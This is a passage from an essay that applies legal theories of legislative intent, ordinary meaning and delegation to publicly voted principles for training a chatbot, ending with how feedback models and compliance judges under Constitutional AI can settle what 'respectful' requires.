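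Possible replies to the business plan include a sneer, a frank assessment, a gentle one, and something irrelevant, such as a soup recipe. The principle about respect rules out the sneer, and other principles or common sense rule out the recipe. The frank and gentle assessments remain, along with perhaps dozens of other replies, so the principle is underdeterminate for this case but not indeterminate.

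A sceptic could reasonably find this unimpressive, because nobody was worried about irrelevant replies such as a recipe. The voter who wanted frankness cares about which of the remaining replies the chatbot gives. Solum accepts that such choices exist. He defines a hard case, in one of his definitions, as one where the legally acceptable results include a win for either side, and he allows that the law leaves many cases unsettled. His argument refutes the claim that the law permits any result, but it does not show that the law settles most of the cases people care about. Solum has also revised some of the article's views since 1987.

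It does show that the sceptic's second step is too strong. Voters who disagree about the business plan may still all have meant to rule out the sneer, so their disagreement doesn't show that nothing settles what the public meant. The sceptic can conclude at most that something is left unsettled. The word "respectful" settles a feedback model's choice between the sneer and the frank assessment, but it may not settle the choice between the frank assessment and the gentle one.

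### "Respectful" and "most respectful"

The public endorsed "AI should be respectful", but the model was instructed to choose the "most respectful" response. A superlative is often more precise than the vague word it comes from. People who disagree about which members of a basketball team are tall can still settle who is tallest with a tape measure. So one might expect "most respectful" to be clearer than "respectful".

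Respect is harder to compare than height because it has several dimensions, including courtesy, candour and deference (roughly, a willingness to leave the decision to the other person). Someone judging which of two replies is more respectful may have to weigh these against one another. Here are three possible replies to the user with the business plan, with invented scores out of ten.

| Reply | Courtesy | Candour | Deference |
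|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Gentle | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Sneering | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a reply meets the standard "should be respectful" if it reaches some minimum score on all three dimensions. Voters may disagree about the minimum, but with any minimum from 2 to 5, the frank and gentle replies pass and the sneering one fails. Voters can therefore agree about all three replies without agreeing on exactly how respectful a reply must be.

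"Most respectful" requires a ranking. The sneering reply still comes last, because it has the lowest score on every dimension. To rank the other two, let *w* be the weight given to candour, and divide the remaining weight equally between courtesy and deference. The total scores are

frank = 9w + 5.5(1 − w)

gentle = 5w + 8.5(1 − w)

The frank reply scores higher if w, the weight on candour, is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With equal weights for all three dimensions, the gentle reply scores higher, by about 7.3 to 6.7. If candour gets half the weight, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.25 to 6.75.

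Each set of weights is a reading of "most respectful". If some admissible readings give candour a weight above 43 per cent and others give it a weight below, the instruction has no determinate answer for these two replies. If they all give it a weight below 43 per cent, the gentle reply is determinately more respectful, even though people may disagree about the exact weights. The formula is crude because it assumes that people can measure courtesy and candour on comparable scales. That is doubtful, and without that assumption it is even less clear which reply is more respectful.

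A voter could endorse the original sentence without any such weights in mind. She might have thought only that a chatbot shouldn't sneer at people or lie to them. The standard may require some weighing too, for example if exceptional courtesy can make up for a slight lack of candour. But that weighing matters mainly for replies that barely pass or barely fail, whereas the superlative can require weighing whenever one reply is better in one way and worse in another.

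The superlative helps when both responses are bad. If the feedback model has to choose between two rude replies, both fail the original "should be respectful", but under "most respectful" it should at least prefer the less rude one. When both replies are respectful enough, the original sentence gives no reason to prefer either, so the feedback model could choose the more useful one. Under the superlative, it should still choose the more respectful one. The wording that Anthropic rejected, "most consistent" with the public's statement, is also a superlative, but it would allow two respectful replies to tie.

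A voter could therefore accept the public's sentence and reject the instruction without contradicting herself. Most people want a waiter to be respectful, but they don't necessarily want the most respectful waiter in the city, who might bow each time he served them.

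## If each voter means something, does the public mean something?

Suppose every participant in 2023 had a definite idea of respect and could have said which reply it favoured in any conversation. A sceptic could still deny that the public had such an idea, because a public has no mind. Lawyers have had this argument about legislatures for nearly a century. Judges often say they want to know what the legislature intended, but a legislature consists of several hundred people. The comparison with voters is reasonable, since *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* counts voters among the lawmakers whose acts fix the content of the law.

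### Congress as a "they"

In 1930 the American law professor Max Radin argued that a legislature has no intention worth looking for. Two or three people draft a statute, many legislators vote against it, and those who vote for it often have different ideas about what it does. He thought it extremely unlikely that several hundred people would picture the same cases when they approved a general word.

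The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle added a more technical argument from voting theory in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992). Suppose three legislators must choose between bills A, B and C. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B and put the winner against C, C becomes law. If they start with B against C and put the winner against A, A becomes law. So C's passage may reflect the order of the votes more than what the majority wanted. This worry is less serious for the 2023 vote, because people voted on each statement separately, not on one version against another.

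Ronald Dworkin's questions in *Law's Empire* (1986) are harder to avoid. He asked whose mental states make up a legislature's intention, which of their mental states count, and how to combine them if they differ. For "AI should be respectful", the candidates include the person who wrote it, the people who agreed with it, the people who disagreed, and the people who never voted on it. This last group was probably the majority, since the average statement received only about 139 votes. A voter's hopes can also differ from her expectations. She may hope that a respectful chatbot will be frank, but expect the company to build one that flatters people. And if half the voters hoped for frankness and half for gentleness, it is unclear what combining their hopes would mean.

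Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds versions of this scepticism among legal realists, pragmatists, followers of Dworkin and *textualists*, who want judges to follow a statute's words rather than the aims of the people who passed it. In his account, these schools all hold that Congress has no intention about the difficult issues that usually reach the courts.

That does not affect the easy cases. If every voter meant to rule out a chatbot that sneers, it is natural to say that the public meant to rule it out, just as we might say that the public dislikes queuing. Collins and Tan (2024), in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, object that a group need not hold a view just because all its members do. Even if every member of a university had the same political opinion, it would not be the university's opinion until the university ratified it through its procedures. This matters for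 a body that has to act, such as a legislature, but a defender of the vote needs only the weaker claim that each voter meant to rule out the sneering chatbot.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

When people disagree, following the majority can produce inconsistent collective judgments even if every individual is consistent, as List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In their simplest example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it.

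| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*, because a group must sometimes choose between following its members on each question and having a rational set of views. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they can bear the loss, yet all three vote against giving up the rise, because each rejects a different premise.

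List and Pettit prove that other voting rules have the same problem. No rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

A group can ensure its judgments are at least consistent by requiring more than a simple majority. If there are *k* propositions, requiring support for each from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects each endorsed proposition, so those who reject at least one can't make up the whole group, even if each of them rejects only one. At least one member therefore accepts every endorsed proposition, and if her judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

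The 2023 threshold of 72.3 per cent in each opinion group was much lower than this, so up to 27.7 per cent of a group might not have agreed with a winning statement. With three winning statements, the dissenters can make up at most 83.1 per cent of the group, so at least 16.9 per cent must agree with all three. With four, the dissenting shares could add up to 110.8 per cent, so it is possible that nobody agrees with all four. A guarantee that someone accepted all 75 principles would have required a threshold of about 98.7 per cent. The vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the public constitution expresses the views of even one person, though people who like honesty probably like respect too, and many participants may have been happy with nearly the whole list.

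### What does the majority want from a balanced chatbot?

The invented electorate for "balanced" shows a similar failure with a single value word. Its three blocs of equal size want to divide the space in an answer equally (E), by evidence (V) or by public opinion (O). Here are the choices of each bloc and of the majority in the three disputed cases.

| Case | E | V | O | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
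| 1. Vaccines and autism | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2. Genetically modified food | X | Y | X | X |
| 3. The tax question | X | X | Y | X |

The majority chooses Y, X, X, a combination that no bloc chooses. If the public's reading of "balanced" is whatever the majority prefers in each case, then every voter has a definite reading and the public has one that none of them shares.

The majority's pattern is coherent in itself, since someone who wanted a side's space to match the average of its evidence and its public support would make the same three choices. For modified food, the average of 95 and 40 is 67.5, which is 17.5 points from X and 22.5 from Y, so this person would choose X. An interpreter could therefore claim that the public believes in a mixture of evidence and popularity, even though every voter would reject that view.

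A real contradiction appears if the blocs also vote on the readings. They all accept that one of the three readings is right, because each bloc thinks its own is. But two thirds reject E's reading, two thirds reject V's and two thirds reject O's.

This outcome is not inevitable. If more than half the voters were in bloc V, the majority would follow V in every case. List and Pettit describe a weaker condition that is also sufficient. Suppose the voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If the number of voters is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. With only cases 1 and 2, the blocs could line up as V, O, E, and the majority would choose as O does. Case 3 makes such a line impossible. Each bloc now disagrees with both of the others in exactly one case, so all three would have to stand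 at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

A stricter threshold avoids the problem by settling fewer cases. Besides the three disputed cases, the blocs faced case 4, the evenly divided question, where they all chose X. For four cases, List and Pettit's formula requires support from more than three quarters of the voters, so only case 4, the shared core, passes. Nobody knows whether the real voters resembled three equal blocs or one large bloc with a few dissenters, so it is unclear how much their majorities would have settled.

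### Meaning only to adopt the words

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that legislators need only a minimal intention, to make law by enacting a text that people will understand as they normally understand such texts. Legislators can share this intention even if some have not read the bill and others vote for it for entirely different reasons. Raz therefore thought that sceptics about legislative intent were looking for more than was needed.

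This fits the participants in 2023 surprisingly well. A person who pressed "Agree" beside "AI should be respectful" presumably wanted chatbots to follow those words in their usual sense, and she could want that without talking to anyone else. But Raz's legislators can rely on courts, precedents and drafting conventions to supply a normal way of understanding a statute, and in 2023 there was no such way of understanding a constitution for a chatbot. The minimal intention therefore covers little more than the ordinary meaning of the sentence. Participants also can't have intended anything about the instruction to choose the "most respectful" response, because the researchers wrote it afterwards.

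Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner went further than Raz and denied that legislatures can have any intention except to enact a text. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, replies that if that were true, judges could not use context and purpose to clear up ambiguities or correct drafting errors. The public's statements need this kind of help more than most statutes do, because they are presumably drafted with less care. For example, a request for an AI that is not scary leaves unclear whether the AI may tell ghost stories.

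### Acting on a shared plan

Richard Ekins, a legal scholar at Oxford, gives a bolder answer in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He accepts that nobody can add up legislators' private intentions, but he thinks it was a mistake to try. *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, in The New Rambler, calls this reply persuasive.

In the theory, as Brand explains it in his review of *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, legislators share a standing intention that a bill should become law if it gets enough votes. Because this intention is conditional, even those who vote against the bill have it. When the bill passes, its content, including details that most of them never noticed, becomes part of what they jointly intend. In a summary quoted in Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Ekins says that "legislative intent is what is proposed for legislative action". He works out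 what a proposal means by asking what a reasonable sole legislator who paid attention to the context would probably have intended by it.

Brand admires the book but doubts that the theory helps in hard cases. He thinks Ekins reaches sensible results by good legal reasoning and then attributes that reasoning to the legislature, though probably no legislator ever thought of it. The more an interpreter idealises the legislature in this way, the less its intention contributes to the interpretation. Brand also argues that an assembly is less likely than a single ruler to have an intention about a case that nobody foresaw, because people contradict one another more often than they contradict themselves.

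Collins and Tan list four obstacles for any theory of real legislative intentions, including Ekins's. Legislators may not coordinate on what a text means. They may not have read it or thought about it. They may hide what they want because they have struck compromises or are voting strategically. And even if they all intend the same thing, the theory still needs a reason to attribute that intention to the legislature. The participants in 2023 had little reason to hide what they wanted, since they had no deals to strike. But the other three obstacles are at least as serious for them as for a legislature.

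They also had no shared plan. They knew that other people were voting, so perhaps they all intended that popular statements should go on the list. But the list and the threshold for getting onto it did not exist yet, so participants could not look up the list as a member of parliament can look up a bill they haven't read. A typical participant voted on about one statement in seven, so if the platform had chosen statements at random, only about one participant in fifty would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

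Collins and Tan's own theory does not require shared intentions. They regard a legislature as an agent with its own point of view, and what it intends by a statute depends on how the statute relates to its other commitments. Such an agent can hold a view that none of its members holds, so Collins and Tan might accept in principle that a public can believe in a mixture of evidence and popularity. But such an agent must also tend, at least now and then, to make its commitments more coherent, and the participants had no procedure for noticing that two of their principles conflicted. Even Congress may not be enough of a group to have intentions. Doerfler (2017) argues in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* that it has none because it lacks a corporation's structure for delegating decisions.

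Brand sketches a more modest way to find an intention in a hard case. An interpreter considers only the legislators who voted for the bill and had thought about that kind of case, then follows the largest group of them who agreed about it. Suppose 120 people agreed that AI should be respectful, and 12 of them had thought about hopeless business plans. If five wanted the chatbot to be frank, four wanted it to be gentle and three wanted it to change the subject, the five who wanted frankness would determine what the American public intended. Brand concedes that there may be no such group, in which case an interpreter gets no guidance from the intention.

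### What a reader would have understood

Many American judges now avoid these difficulties by looking for a law's *original public meaning*, which is what its words would have communicated to people when it was adopted, rather than what its authors intended. Visitors to a park can understand the sign on the gate without knowing how the council voted.

Of the constructive answers, this one best suits people who voted separately online, because it doesn't require them to have debated a text or agreed on a plan for applying it. They were also readers, since they had to understand a statement to vote on it. The question is then whether readers understood it the same way, which researchers can test.

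Tobia (2020) ran the best-known tests in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*. Judges who want to know how ordinary people understand a word usually consult a dictionary, and some now search a *corpus*, a large collection of texts, to see how people use it. In *MetaRules for Ordinary Meaning*, a response to Tobia, Krishnakumar (2021) notes that courts increasingly treat dictionary definitions as neutral and sometimes decisive evidence. Tobia tested whether dictionaries and corpora lead to the answers that ordinary people give.

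In his first experiment, Tobia divided 206 people into three groups. The first group said whether each of ten things, such as a bus, a bicycle and an aeroplane, was a vehicle. The second group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", but Tobia had replaced the word with the made-up noun "ailac" so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The third group saw corpus data about "ailac", including words that often appear near it, such as "electric" and "motor". Most of the first group counted bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, but most of the third group did not.

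He then asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public about 25 things, and the three groups gave very similar answers. Another experiment, with 2,835 people, covered ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "food". Corpora tended to be too narrow and dictionaries too broad. For example, 32.3 per cent of the judges who used the dictionary definition classed a pair of crutches as a vehicle, compared with 8.3 per cent of those who used the ordinary word. On average, relying on a dictionary or a corpus alone gave the wrong answer about 20 to 35 per cent of the time, and for some of the hardest items 80 to 100 per cent of the people who did so were wrong.

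Tobia needed a rule for turning people's judgements into an ordinary meaning before he could call an answer wrong. He tried three cutoffs, counting a thing as a vehicle if 50, 75 or 90 per cent of people did, and took no position on which was correct. The average error for judges who used the dictionary rose from 29.9 per cent with the lowest cutoff to 50.8 per cent with the highest.

The result most relevant to the vote is that people split roughly in half over whether a canoe is a vehicle, as do judges and law students. Tobia suggests that there may be no clear fact about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes canoes. This resembles the sceptic's inference from disagreement to indeterminacy, which failed for Lawrence Burr's chicken coop. The inference is harder to resist here because, if a word's ordinary meaning is just how ordinary people understand it, nothing beyond their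 understanding could make half of them wrong.

The problem of the three blocs also affects surveys. If researchers asked that electorate which responses were more balanced, two thirds would say Y for vaccines, two thirds would say X for modified food, and two thirds would say X for the tax question. With a cutoff of 50 per cent, the researchers would report Y, X, X as the ordinary meaning of "balanced", though nobody understands the word that way. With a cutoff of 75 per cent, they could report a result only for case 4.

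### Is an average reader the right reader?

Tobia's participants judged the bare noun "vehicle", not a rule containing it. He acknowledges that context can change the answer. A ban on "any and all vehicles" might well cover bicycles, but a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might not. People may also read words differently in a law. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, a later study, argues for a presumption of legal meaning, roughly that words in a statute have their legal sense unless there is reason to think otherwise. We don't know what presumption people bring to a one-line rule for a chatbot.

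Lee and Mouritsen, who had developed the corpus method that Tobia tested, answered its critics at length in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021). Lee later joined Tobia and Egbert in proposing a compromise in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (2023), where they recommend that judges who look for ordinary meaning sometimes combine surveys and corpora with dictionaries and the other traditional tools. Several imperfect methods that agree are better evidence than one. But if people really are divided about canoes, a good combination of methods should show that division.

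A more basic objection is that a survey measures the wrong thing. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes this research as checking whether textualist judges have found the "right answer" about what a law ordinarily means. A textualist could reply that she has an ideal reader in mind, like the reasonable person in negligence law. A court doesn't poll motorists to decide whether a driver was careful. The ideal reader would consider the whole text, notice how its parts fit together and perhaps see that one reading of "balanced" makes better sense than the other two.

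Public meaning then no longer depends on how the three blocs add up, but this approach is open to Brand's complaint about Ekins. The more careful and well informed the reader becomes, the less we can learn from her conclusions about the people who voted. An ideal reader might conclude, perhaps correctly, that respect requires the chatbot to be frank about the business plan. But if actual Americans in 2023 were as divided about the frank reply as they are about canoes, it would be misleading to say that the public understood the rule this way.

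## Does endorsing a vague word hand its interpretation to someone else?

A defender of the vote might accept that Americans were divided about the frank reply but deny that this was a problem. Perhaps the voters chose a loose word so that somebody else could work out the details. Legislators do this when they require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and, as Sunstein points out, leave others to specify what the word means "at the point of application". If the voters did something similar, the sceptic is right that whoever applies "respectful" decides what it requires, but that is not sinister, because the voters wanted someone else to decide.

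### Why would anyone choose a vague word?

Drafters can have good reasons to be vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) mentions two: a vague text can win votes from legislators who read it differently, and it can be adapted to circumstances nobody foresaw.

Vagueness can also postpone a conflict. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of cost to explain why constitution drafters put off decisions. *Decision costs* are the costs of reaching an agreement, which are high when the parties mistrust one another, hold out for more or face a deadline. *Error costs* arise when a decision turns out worse than its makers expected. In the 1990s, for example, Taiwan's main opposition party pushed for limits on the president's power, thinking it would do better in parliamentary elections. After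 it won the presidency in 2000, the limits it had asked for hampered it.

The debate over the American workplace safety law of 1970 shows how a vague phrase can help legislators agree. An early draft required the Secretary of Labor to set standards under which no employee would suffer any impairment of health. Senator Javits worried that this might require absolute safety, so a committee added the word "feasibly". Senator Dominick thought the provision, taken literally, could still close every business in the country, and tried to delete it. He and his supporters settled for a duty to protect workers from material harm by toxic substances "to the extent feasible".

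Ten years later, people were still arguing about what Congress had agreed to. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about exposure to benzene, the government said "feasible" required the strictest limit that industry could meet with available technology at a bearable cost. Its opponents said the benefits of a limit had to justify the costs. Justice William Rehnquist, after reviewing the phrase's history, called the feasibility requirement a "legislative mirage" that appeared "to some Members but not to others". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three other justices, thought the Act's meaning was plain.

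Most of these motives don't fit the people who voted for "AI should be respectful". They weren't bargaining with anyone, and any who didn't suspect that others read the word differently can't have chosen it to postpone a disagreement. Some voters may have wanted flexibility, though, and that possibility best supports the idea that they meant to delegate the word's interpretation.

### A decision that India put off

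*Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies* (Lerner 2010) and Lerner's later book *Making Constitutions in Deeply Divided Societies* describe how countries that disagree about their basic character can still write a constitution by leaving the worst disputes for later. One of her examples is India, whose Constituent Assembly argued about a national language throughout its work from 1946 to 1949. Some members wanted a single language, as in the nation-states of Europe. But India had eighteen languages with more than a million speakers each, and none was spoken by a majority.

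The Assembly avoided choosing a national language. It made Hindi the "official language of the Union", kept English for official purposes and recognised fourteen other languages. A parliamentary committee was to revisit the question after fifteen years. In the 1960s, after riots in states where most people did not speak Hindi, parliament gave up on uniting the country around one indigenous language, and the interim arrangement became permanent.

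The Assembly also put off a decision on family law, which differed between religious communities. The constitution called for a uniform civil code, but only in a section that no court could enforce. Parliament secularised Hindu law in the 1950s and largely left Muslim law in force. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a divorced Muslim woman's right to maintenance and called for the uniform code. Muslim religious authorities saw the ruling as an attack on Muslim identity. Parliament responded in 1986 with a law that excluded divorced Muslim women from the provision the court had relied on.

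Lerner thinks deferral lets a constitution represent the people as they are, and India's people were divided. But she warns that deferral can bring courts into conflict with legislatures, that temporary compromises can become very hard to change, and that the delay often harms women. Still, nobody in the Assembly could have thought the language question was settled, and the constitution named the body that would revisit it.

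### Why silence is hard to interpret

Ginsburg and Dixon are mainly interested in explicit clauses like these, under which a matter will be settled "by law", that is, by the legislature. Of the 981 national constitutions they examined, 579 (59 per cent) left at least one of 120 listed issues to ordinary law.

They find vague clauses much harder to interpret. The drafters may have meant to delegate a decision or to keep the matter out of the constitution, or they may have overlooked it. Even when people agree that the drafters meant to delegate, they can disagree about whether a court or the legislature should decide.

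In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional "by law" clause was associated with about a 5 per cent lower risk that a constitution would be replaced, while vagueness was not significantly related to how long constitutions lasted. They suggest that legislatures are better placed than courts to correct mistakes. The finding is only a correlation, and they measured vagueness by the number of words per topic, a crude measure because a long clause can also be vague.

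The vote for respect resembles a vague clause. An explicit version of the statement would have been something like "AI should be respectful, and the company that makes it will decide what that means". Some participants would still have pressed "Agree", but probably fewer.

American courts often used to presume that if a statute was ambiguous, Congress had wanted the agency in charge of it to resolve the ambiguity, even if Congress hadn't said so. Bressman's *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation* calls this presumption a legal fiction. Its critics say that Congress is unlikely to think about delegating interpretive authority at all, or at least not in the way the Supreme Court imagined. The Court abandoned the presumption in 2024, though Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

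### Power and authority

Suppose you give your neighbour a key and ask her to keep the house nice while you are away. She now has the power to repaint your kitchen, but not the authority. If you had told your sister she could redecorate but forgotten to give her a key, she would have the authority without the power.

*Interpretive power* is the ability to settle in practice how a principle applies where the people who endorsed it left this open. Interpretive authority is the right to do so. A company that trains a chatbot to be "respectful" clearly has the power, since the chatbot will treat users in some particular way. It doesn't follow that the voters who endorsed the word gave the company the authority.

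The authority to interpret a word also has limits. If you ask your neighbour to paint the kitchen a cheerful colour, she may choose between yellow and orange, but if she paints it black she hasn't done what you asked. Likewise, even if the voters did leave the interpretation of "respectful" to the developer, a chatbot that sneers at users would still violate the principle. The sceptic's claim that whoever applies the words decides what they require is therefore too strong, even where interpretation has been delegated.

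It can be hard to tell where an interpreter's freedom to read a vague word ends. In the benzene case, the Secretary declined to set a stricter exposure limit for some industries because varying the limit by industry would be difficult to administer. Rehnquist replied that if "feasible" covered administrative difficulty, the Secretary could reject a stricter standard for any reason, including a political one.

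### When does silence give permission?

Suppose your neighbour carries yellow paint into your kitchen. If you see her, know what she plans to do with the paint and could stop her just by objecting, your silence is good evidence that you don't mind, but it is no evidence if you are asleep.

Similarly, when people endorse a vague word, their silence about how it applies counts as delegation only if they know they are leaving a choice open, know who will make it, and can review the choice or take the power back. An explicit delegation can be valid without review, as when a will leaves some decisions to an executor, but silence means little if people had no chance to object.

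Congress meets these conditions fairly well. During the Senate debate on workplace safety, Senator Saxbe said that the terms "are going to have to be identified", so at least one senator saw that the wording left something open. Congressional drafters generally seem to know that their wording can leave things open. *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation*, which compares surveys of people who draft laws and people who draft regulations, reports that 94 per cent of congressional respondents thought legislative history was meant to shape how agencies interpret deliberate ambiguities. Those respondents almost certainly believed that Congress leaves some ambiguities on purpose and that agencies will resolve them. Only 65 per cent of the agency drafters agreed about the role of legislative history, so the two groups may understand the arrangement differently.

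The Act also names the Secretary of Labor to set the standards, but Congress can amend the law and the courts can reject a standard. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the benzene limit as beyond the agency's authority. It left open whether the agency had to weigh costs against benefits. The Court took up that question in 1981, in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan*, and upheld a cotton dust limit that the agency had set without weighing them.

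Congress may be wrong to delegate even when it does so knowingly. Rehnquist thought that elected legislators should choose between future deaths and the cost of preventing them. He cited John Locke, who held that the people give a legislature the power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". Nobody joined Rehnquist's opinion in 1980, and only Chief Justice Burger joined him when he repeated the objection in 1981. But his argument has some force against any developer who claims that a vote for one vague word lets it interpret that word however it likes.

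Ginsburg and Dixon note that the people who write a constitution usually can't supervise those who fill in the details, and some constitutions even bar their drafters from the next parliament. If delegation required the endorsers themselves to be able to review the choice, India's Assembly might have delegated nothing, which would be an odd conclusion. A better condition is that either the endorsers or the people they act for must be able to review it. Indians could vote out a parliament whose language policy they disliked.

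### Did the voters delegate to the developer?

The participants in 2023 meet these conditions much less well than Congress does. Some must have realised that "respectful" leaves hard cases open. But a voter who thinks respect obviously means frankness hasn't knowingly left the business plan case for anyone else to decide, because she thinks her instruction already settles it. Marti and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their answers, which suggests that voters like her may be common.

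A voter who has never thought about business plans, by contrast, has no interpretation for the developer to override, and she may be content for someone else to decide. Some people could therefore be delegating the decision while others are giving an instruction with the same vote, and the developer cannot tell them apart by counting clicks.

Voters probably also didn't know who would decide. They were proposing rules for a chatbot, so they presumably expected a company to be involved, but few of them probably imagined that a language model would judge.

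The voters also had no procedure for inspecting the feedback model's judgements or withdrawing their support. Anyone who disliked the chatbot could refuse to use it, whether or not they had voted. He and colleagues point out that this kind of rule-making also leaves no counterpart to legislative history, the reports and debates that help courts resolve ambiguities in a statute.

The vote therefore gave Anthropic little authority to choose between rival readings. A company doesn't need a public vote to train its own model, so this doesn't mean Anthropic did anything improper. But if it picks one of several readings, it should defend the choice on its merits and not say that the public left the decision to the company.

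### Would the voters have preferred a rulebook?

The best reply on the developer's behalf is that these conditions are too formal for ordinary life. A manager who tells a new receptionist to be respectful to visitors expects her to work out what that requires, and would doubt her judgment if she asked for a manual covering every kind of visitor. People who ask for a respectful chatbot may likewise expect someone sensible to judge the cases, and be annoyed to get a rulebook instead.

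A rulebook might also work badly. Sunstein discusses the complaint that rules are "obtuse", or too crude for the variety of human affairs, and he regards some lawmaking at the point of application as part of the rule of law. A rule that the chatbot must never criticise a user's religious beliefs might sound respectful, but it could stop the chatbot from helping a theology student who asks for objections to her essay.

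This reply is probably right about many voters. It also suggests that we should require only modest knowledge for delegation. A voter doesn't need to foresee the hopeless business plan to delegate a decision about it, as long as she realises that some cases will call for judgement and is happy for someone else to exercise it.

But the manager has interviewed the receptionist, can hear how she talks to visitors, and can correct her after the first complaint. Without these safeguards, the manager might well want a manual. He and his colleagues make a similar point about law, where they think the value of broad standards depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation.

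The receptionist also has less discretion than the reply requires. The manager trusts her to apply the ordinary idea of respect, not to replace it with her own. If she greets visitors by listing the flaws in their business plans, she can't defend herself by saying "respectful" is a vague word.

In the invented electorate, a voter in bloc V, who wants each side's space to match the evidence for it, may be glad to let someone else judge how strong the evidence about vaccines is. That doesn't mean she has authorised anyone to devote half of an answer to the claim that vaccines cause autism just because another bloc takes "balanced" to mean equal space.

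## Who settles the meaning when a model is trained on the words?

A company that trains a chatbot to be "respectful" has to decide what the word requires, whether or not the voters authorised it to. For the user with the hopeless business plan, a feedback model supplies the preference between the frank reply and the gentle one during training. But the company chose that model, wrote its prompt, and decides which tests the finished chatbot must pass. Most of these decisions look like engineering, yet they can change what "respectful" means in practice.

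### Principles that don't apply

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model usually gets one randomly chosen principle at a time. He et al. point out that nothing in the procedure checks whether the principle applies to the conversation. If the model gets a principle about disability when comparing two replies about a business plan, it still has to pick one of the replies.

The feedback model's own bias could outweigh the principles that bear on a case. Suppose that six of the 75 public principles bear on the business plan, and that four of these favour the frank reply and two the gentle one. The other 69 don't favour either reply, but on those the model picks the gentle one 60 per cent of the time because it has a general bias towards soothing prose. If it draws each principle once, the gentle reply wins 2 + 41.4 = 43.4 comparisons on average, and the frank reply wins 4 + 27.6 = 31.6.

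Developers commonly assume that the chance of one reply beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(gentle beats frank) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − f))

Here g and f are the scores the preference model learns to give the gentle and frank replies. The gentle reply won about 58 per cent of the comparisons, so g ends up about 0.32 higher than f, and training pushes the chatbot towards gentleness. Yet the principles relevant to the business plan favoured frankness by two to one. These figures are invented, but a real feedback model could easily have such a bias.

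Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term *alignment discretion* for the latitude a human or machine judge has in deciding which reply is better. If the principles all favour the same reply, they think the judge has no discretion. If the principles conflict, the judge has to prioritise some of them. If no principle favours either reply, nothing constrains the judge.

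The company can also change the result of a conflict by changing how it combines the principles. Suppose a principle about accuracy favours the frank reply, while principles about respect and good manners favour the gentle one. A majority vote among the principles would select the gentle reply. If the company instead follows whichever relevant principle has best predicted people's choices in the past, and that is the one about accuracy, the frank reply wins. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes running several such procedures on the same principles. If their results often differ, the written constitution leaves a lot open for the procedure to settle.

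### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues tested how much judgments of compliance depend on the choice of judge. They used five language models that anyone can download: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Each model labeled the same chatbot replies as complying or not complying with the same rules. The 56 rules came from Anthropic's own constitution, not the public one, and were reworded as requirements beginning "Your response must". The replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then a few of the most disputed on 5,000.

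For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules in more than 85 per cent. One of those two requires a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the judges disagreed about it in 94 per cent of conversations.

The figure for the 20 rules is less dramatic than it sounds, because one dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer one time in eight, they would fail to be unanimous about half the time. He and colleagues also report the *entropy* of the verdicts, which measures how evenly the judges split. If p is the share of judges who answer yes, the entropy in bits is

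H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the judges are unanimous, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. The rule about equality had an average entropy of 0.81, more than four-to-one splits alone could produce. Together with the 94 per cent figure, this implies that the judges split three to two in roughly 53 per cent of conversations and four to one in roughly 41 per cent, so one eccentric judge can't explain the disagreement.

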